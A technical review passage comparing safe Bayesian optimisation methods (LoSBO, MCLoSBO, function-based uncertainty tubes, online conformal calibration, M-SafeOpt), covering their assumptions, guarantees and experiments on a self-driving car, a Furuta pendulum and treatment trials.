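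Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety functions in 2025 and tested it on a real car. Their algorithm, MCLoSBO, takes a separate Lipschitz constant L_i and noise limit E_i for each safety function, and an input must pass the test for all of them. The objective needs neither. The printed formula for the safe set subtracts the distance from any certified input, which would let a good reading at one input certify the neighbors of another. The proof correctly uses the distance from the input that produced the reading.

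The researchers tuned at most three parameters of a steering controller that keeps a self-driving car on a planned path. One constraint limited the car's deviation from the path to 2 metres. The other required the car's turning rate to stay below 0.2 radians per second while it recovered from an artificial 1-metre deviation, which the researchers injected on a straight stretch driven at about 55 km/h. The second constraint excluded controllers that follow curves closely but oscillate on straights.

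The car could not stop after every lap, so each new setting had to be ready before the previous lap's result arrived. MCLoSBO therefore added the GP's prediction as a temporary data point when choosing the next setting. It certified settings from completed measurements only, so the predicted point could not affect safety. In simulations with two and three parameters, this version found better controllers than the one that waited for each result.

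Menn and colleagues also refitted the kernel during some simulated searches, which LoSBO's certificate permits. They say that refitting it during SafeOpt-MC searches had led to safety violations in earlier applications. Refitting made MCLoSBO's results more variable and sometimes worse, but no simulated run violated a constraint, either with MCLoSBO or with SafeOpt-MC, whose kernel was kept fixed.

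On the car, a 15-lap search with one free parameter improved the objective by 70%. A second search, over all three parameters, improved it by about 28% from its own starting point in 13 laps. Neither search had any safety violations.

The constraint on the turning rate determined how fast the second search could expand. Its margin cannot exceed 0.2, and the noise limit in the simulations was 0.1. With the Lipschitz constant of 1.5 that the researchers used on the car, one reading can certify only settings within 0.067 of it, on a scale where each parameter runs from 0 to 1. In three dimensions, 13 balls of that radius cover at most 1.6% of the possible settings. The search could not have reached a controller far from its start, even if every setting in between had been safe.

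Communication faults also gave the optimiser some false measurements during the tests. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to them, but their safety proof does not cover such faults. If a reading is too high by more than E, the certified ball is too large, and it stays in the safe set for the rest of the run. The two searches may have been safe because the errors were small, or because they occurred where the safety margin was large.

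### Is a Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

LoSBO helps only if users can supply the Lipschitz bound L more reliably than the RKHS-norm bound B. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) argue that a Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm but typically just as unknown.

Fiedler and colleagues can reply that the original SafeOpt already requires L in addition to B. LoSBO drops B and adds no other assumption about the function, although it needs a hard limit on the noise. The objection is stronger when LoSBO is compared with versions of SafeOpt that use only the GP, because users of those versions would have to supply L for the first time.

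Fiedler and colleagues' main argument is that the Lipschitz bound L corresponds to something engineers already study in sensitivity analysis. In their 2025 summary, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and write that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. No comparable method exists for turning such knowledge into a useful norm bound.

Small simulator errors also do far less harm to a slope limit. If the simulated function f̃ has Lipschitz constant L and is never wrong by more than e, then

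f(x) ≥ f(x') − L · d(x', x) − 2e

The user can therefore use the simulator's L and add 2e to the noise limit. In the earlier example, an error of up to 0.01 reduces the certified distance from 0.09 to 0.088, even if the real function has fast ripples that the simulator lacks. The same ripples could require a much larger B for the norm bound. Nobody knows L exactly, but an engineer can use a good simulator to get a safe certificate without knowing B.

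Choosing Lipschitz constants for the car experiments still took a lot of judgement. For the turning-rate constraint, Menn and colleagues used a constant of 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car, citing expert knowledge and what they had learned from simulation. Halving the constant doubles how far from each reading the method can certify safety. For the deviation from the path, they used 4 on the car with one parameter and 10 with three. The searches were safe, but the experiments could not confirm that the smaller constants were valid.

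#### Estimating L from data

Measurements give only a lower bound on L, as they do for the norm. If two readings y and y' are taken at distance d, L is at least (|y − y'| − 2E)/d, but the function may be steeper elsewhere. For the robot that loses stability between neighbouring gain settings, L is at least about 7 per length scale. As with B, the engineer could learn this from measurements only by trying the unsafe setting. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimation during the search for this reason. Tokmak and colleagues add that existing estimators for L are either heuristic or have guarantees that assume a random function.

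#### One steep region slows the whole search

L has to cover the steepest part of the function, even if the search never goes there. Suppose a controller's score has a slope of at most 1 over most of the range and 10 near the edge of stability. L must then be at least 10. With L = 10 and the reading and noise limit above, LoSBO certifies inputs up to 0.09 away, although inputs up to 0.9 away would be safe in the flat part. To use the smaller slope there, the user would have to know where the steep part begins. If the score jumps, no finite L is valid for a continuous range of settings.

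If the function is steep along one parameter and flat along another, the user can measure distance differently in each direction. With slopes of at most 10 and 1, the test becomes y − E − 10|Δ_1| − |Δ_2| ≥ h, where Δ_1 and Δ_2 are the changes in the two parameters. LoSBO's proof allows any metric, so the guarantee still holds, and the test certifies settings ten times as far away along the flatter parameter as a single slope bound of 10 would.

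#### Noise without a limit

Normal noise has no largest value, so no finite E makes the guarantee certain. But a user who accepts a failure probability δ can choose an E that probably holds for the whole run. For sub-Gaussian noise with scale R and n measurements, it is enough to set

E = R √(2 ln(n/δ))

Each reading then exceeds its true value by more than E with probability at most δ/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the n readings does. This holds no matter how the algorithm chooses its inputs. For R = 0.1, n = 30 and δ = 0.01, E is 0.40, and a reading of 1 certifies inputs up to 0.06 away instead of 0.09.

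The guarantee is no longer deterministic, but the certificate still does not depend on the kernel or the norm. Rare sensor faults remain a problem because E must cover the largest possible error. If a reading can be wrong by 2, E must be at least 2, and a reading of 1 cannot certify any point as safe.

### Uncertainty tubes from sampled functions

Tokmak and colleagues propose a certificate that needs neither L nor B. The user supplies a random model of the unknown function, consisting of fixed basis functions with random coefficients, and a noise distribution. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

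1. Draw random coefficients and simulated noise for the readings.
2. Change the coefficients as little as possible so that the function passes through the readings minus the simulated noise.
3. Repeat this many times, and use the lowest and highest sampled values at each input as the lower and upper bounds.
4. Certify the inputs whose lower bounds are at least h.

The result is an uncertainty tube with no width factor. Its shape comes from the sampled functions, which may contain jumps. One example uses Haar wavelets, which are step functions, and the tube contains a discontinuous function that most kernels would exclude.

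The required number of samples comes from the scenario approach, which some of the same researchers used in an earlier algorithm to estimate the RKHS norm. For a grid of 1,000 inputs, the standard formula needs 21,338 functions to keep the tube's failure probability below 10% with 99.9% confidence. A refined calculation needs fewer because only a few of the sampled functions touch the edge of the tube. In the researchers' example, it drew 1,877 functions in total, used a final set of 674, and gave a mostly narrower tube.

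The 10% applies to each step of the search separately. If every trial failed independently at that rate, 88% of 20-trial searches would include at least one unsafe trial. The actual rate may be much lower, because the algorithm may not try an unsafe input even when the tube misses the function somewhere. But keeping the failure probability of a 20-trial search to 1% would require a limit of 0.05% at each step. With the standard formula, that takes about 4.3 million sampled functions per step.

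The guarantee also assumes that, given the data, the unknown function is drawn independently from the same distribution as the sampled functions. This assumption is open to the same objection as the estimates based on random norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling distribution is itself a modelling assumption and generally differs from the Bayesian posterior. Because of this difference, a correct prior does not ensure that the assumption holds after the first measurement, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret.

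They tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum in 20 iterations without an unsafe experiment, using Matérn basis functions with a length scale of 0.01 and normally distributed coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.1. They no longer needed a norm bound, but they still had to choose the kernel, the length scale and the typical size of the function. In the simulated search, the test function came from the same model as the samples, so this did not test whether the model was right either. They name robustness to a wrong model as future work.

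Safety and exploration still conflict when the model allows jumps. If the sampled functions often drop suddenly, the tube allows for the robot that loses stability between neighbouring settings, but the lower bound is low next to every safe reading, so the search can hardly expand. If jumps are rare in the model, the search expands more easily, but the tube may exclude the robot's actual drop.

### Limiting the rate of violations

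A method that learns from its own safety violations can avoid assumptions about the function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies this idea to SafeOpt. Conformal prediction adjusts uncertainty intervals according to how often they have been wrong, and the online version does this after every observation.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, use the same procedure and set out its formulas. The user chooses a permitted violation rate α for a search of T trials. The algorithm certifies inputs from the GP band as usual, but changes β according to a running number called the excess. An unsafe trial raises the excess and a safe one lowers it:

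excess_{t+1} = excess_t + η · (err_t − α')

Here err_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η controls the speed of adjustment, and α' is a target rate calculated from α, T, η and the initial excess. The next width factor is the β for which a standard normal variable lies within ±β with probability equal to the excess. For example, if the excess is 0.95, β is 1.96. If the excess is 0 or below, β is 0, and if it is 1 or above, β is infinite.

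When β is infinite, only the seeds are certified, so no further violation can occur until safe trials have brought the excess back below 1. With the right value of α', this ensures that at most αT of the T trials are unsafe. The guarantee holds for any function and any kernel, provided the seeds are safe and the algorithm can tell after each trial whether it was unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also treat observations with a known amount of noise, for which the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

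The same mechanism shrinks β after safe trials. Suppose T = 100, α = 10%, η = 1 and the initial excess is 0.5, which gives α' = 0.086. Six safe trials bring β down from 0.67 to 0, after which the algorithm certifies any input whose posterior mean is at least h. After 40 safe trials, the excess is so far below zero that three unsafe trials in a row would still leave β at 0. The algorithm still meets its guarantee on the violation rate, but it does so by using violations as feedback to adjust β.

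Limiting the rate of violations cannot produce a hard safety guarantee. With 30 trials and α = 1%, the limit is 0.3 violations, so none are allowed. The algorithm then never leaves the seed set, because without assumptions about f it cannot rule out an unsafe value anywhere else. At α = 5%, one violation is allowed, which is useful for a replaceable robot but not if the violation injures a patient. The rate also doesn't reflect severity, so a slightly painful stimulation counts the same as a dangerous one.

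Avery and colleagues apply the method to trials where a new treatment must not be much worse than standard care. When a patient receives the new treatment, nobody observes their outcome under standard care, so the algorithm uses data from earlier patients to calculate an upper limit that this outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. It then requires the new treatment's outcome to come within a tolerance of that limit.

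Because the estimated limit can be wrong, the algorithm targets a lower violation rate, (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For α = 5% and ε = 1%, this is about 4%. If the constraint contains four such estimates, the target drops to about 1%, and the algorithm often falls back on standard care. The calculation assumes that the earlier patients, suitably weighted, are comparable to the new ones.

Their theorem states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The online method only limits the proportion of unsafe trials over the whole run, so the permitted violations could all fall on the first patients. In simulations of a chemical reaction and film recommendations, the violation rates stayed below the limit. Avery and colleagues write that controlling this rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones.

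### When one setting always affects safety the same way

Some safety functions are monotone in one variable. A higher dose of a drug is usually more toxic, and a robot that accelerates harder is usually less safe. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, use this structure to make safe searches more efficient. Their safety function g(s, x) increases with s, and a trial is safe if g(s, x) is at most a threshold h. They assume that s = 0 is safe for every x.

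Monotonicity alone cannot certify a higher dose. If a dose of 5 is safe, every lower dose is safe too, but a dose of 6 may not be. To move upwards, an algorithm needs a limit on how quickly toxicity can rise. Losalka and Scarlett get this limit from the GP band and certify an input if the upper confidence bound on g is at most h. Their method therefore still requires sub-Gaussian noise and a bound on the RKHS norm of g, and a wrong norm bound is as dangerous as in SafeOpt.

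Monotonicity improves the search. For each x, the safe values of s form an interval starting at 0, so the algorithm, M-SafeOpt, only has to find the interval's upper end. Since every x has a safe starting point, an unsafe region cannot separate the best input from the seeds. M-SafeOpt expands an interval only if a better objective value may lie beyond its end, and it drops values of x that it can show are worse than others.

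With these restrictions, the average shortfall against the best safe input goes to zero as the search continues, whereas expanding a safe set can otherwise require many trials at poor inputs. The result also requires the user to know how fast the objective can rise with s and a minimum rate at which g rises with s. In a clinical trial, a small average shortfall would mean that both participants and later patients benefit.

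The assumption about s = 0 fits some applications better than others. Giving no drug is a natural safe choice for everyone if x describes a patient's age and other characteristics, but if x contains the doses of other drugs, omitting the first drug does not make high doses of the others safe. Losalka and Scarlett note that their algorithms can start from an ordinary seed set instead, but the search can then reach only points it can certify as safe from that set.

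The table compares what each method promises if its assumptions hold. All of them also assume safe seeds.

| Method | What the user must know | Kind of guarantee | Violations excluded or rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoSBO and LoS-GP-UCB | Lipschitz constant L; noise limit E | Certain, for the whole run | Excluded |
| MCLoSBO | L_i and E_i for every safety function | Certain, for the whole run | Excluded |
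| LoSBO with sub-Gaussian noise | L; noise scale R; number of measurements | Probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run | Excluded up to δ |
| Function-based tubes | A distribution that the unknown function shares with the samples; the noise distribution | Probability at least 1 − ν at each step, with confidence 1 − κ | Limited at each step; risks add up over the run |
| Online conformal calibration | Whether each past trial was safe | At most a proportion α of the trials unsafe | Rationed |
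| Conformal calibration against standard care | Comparable earlier patients, or correct weights for them | Violation rate of at most α | Rationed |
| M-SafeOpt | Norm bound and noise scale; which variable is monotone; growth rates for efficiency | High probability for the whole run | Excluded up to the chosen failure probability |
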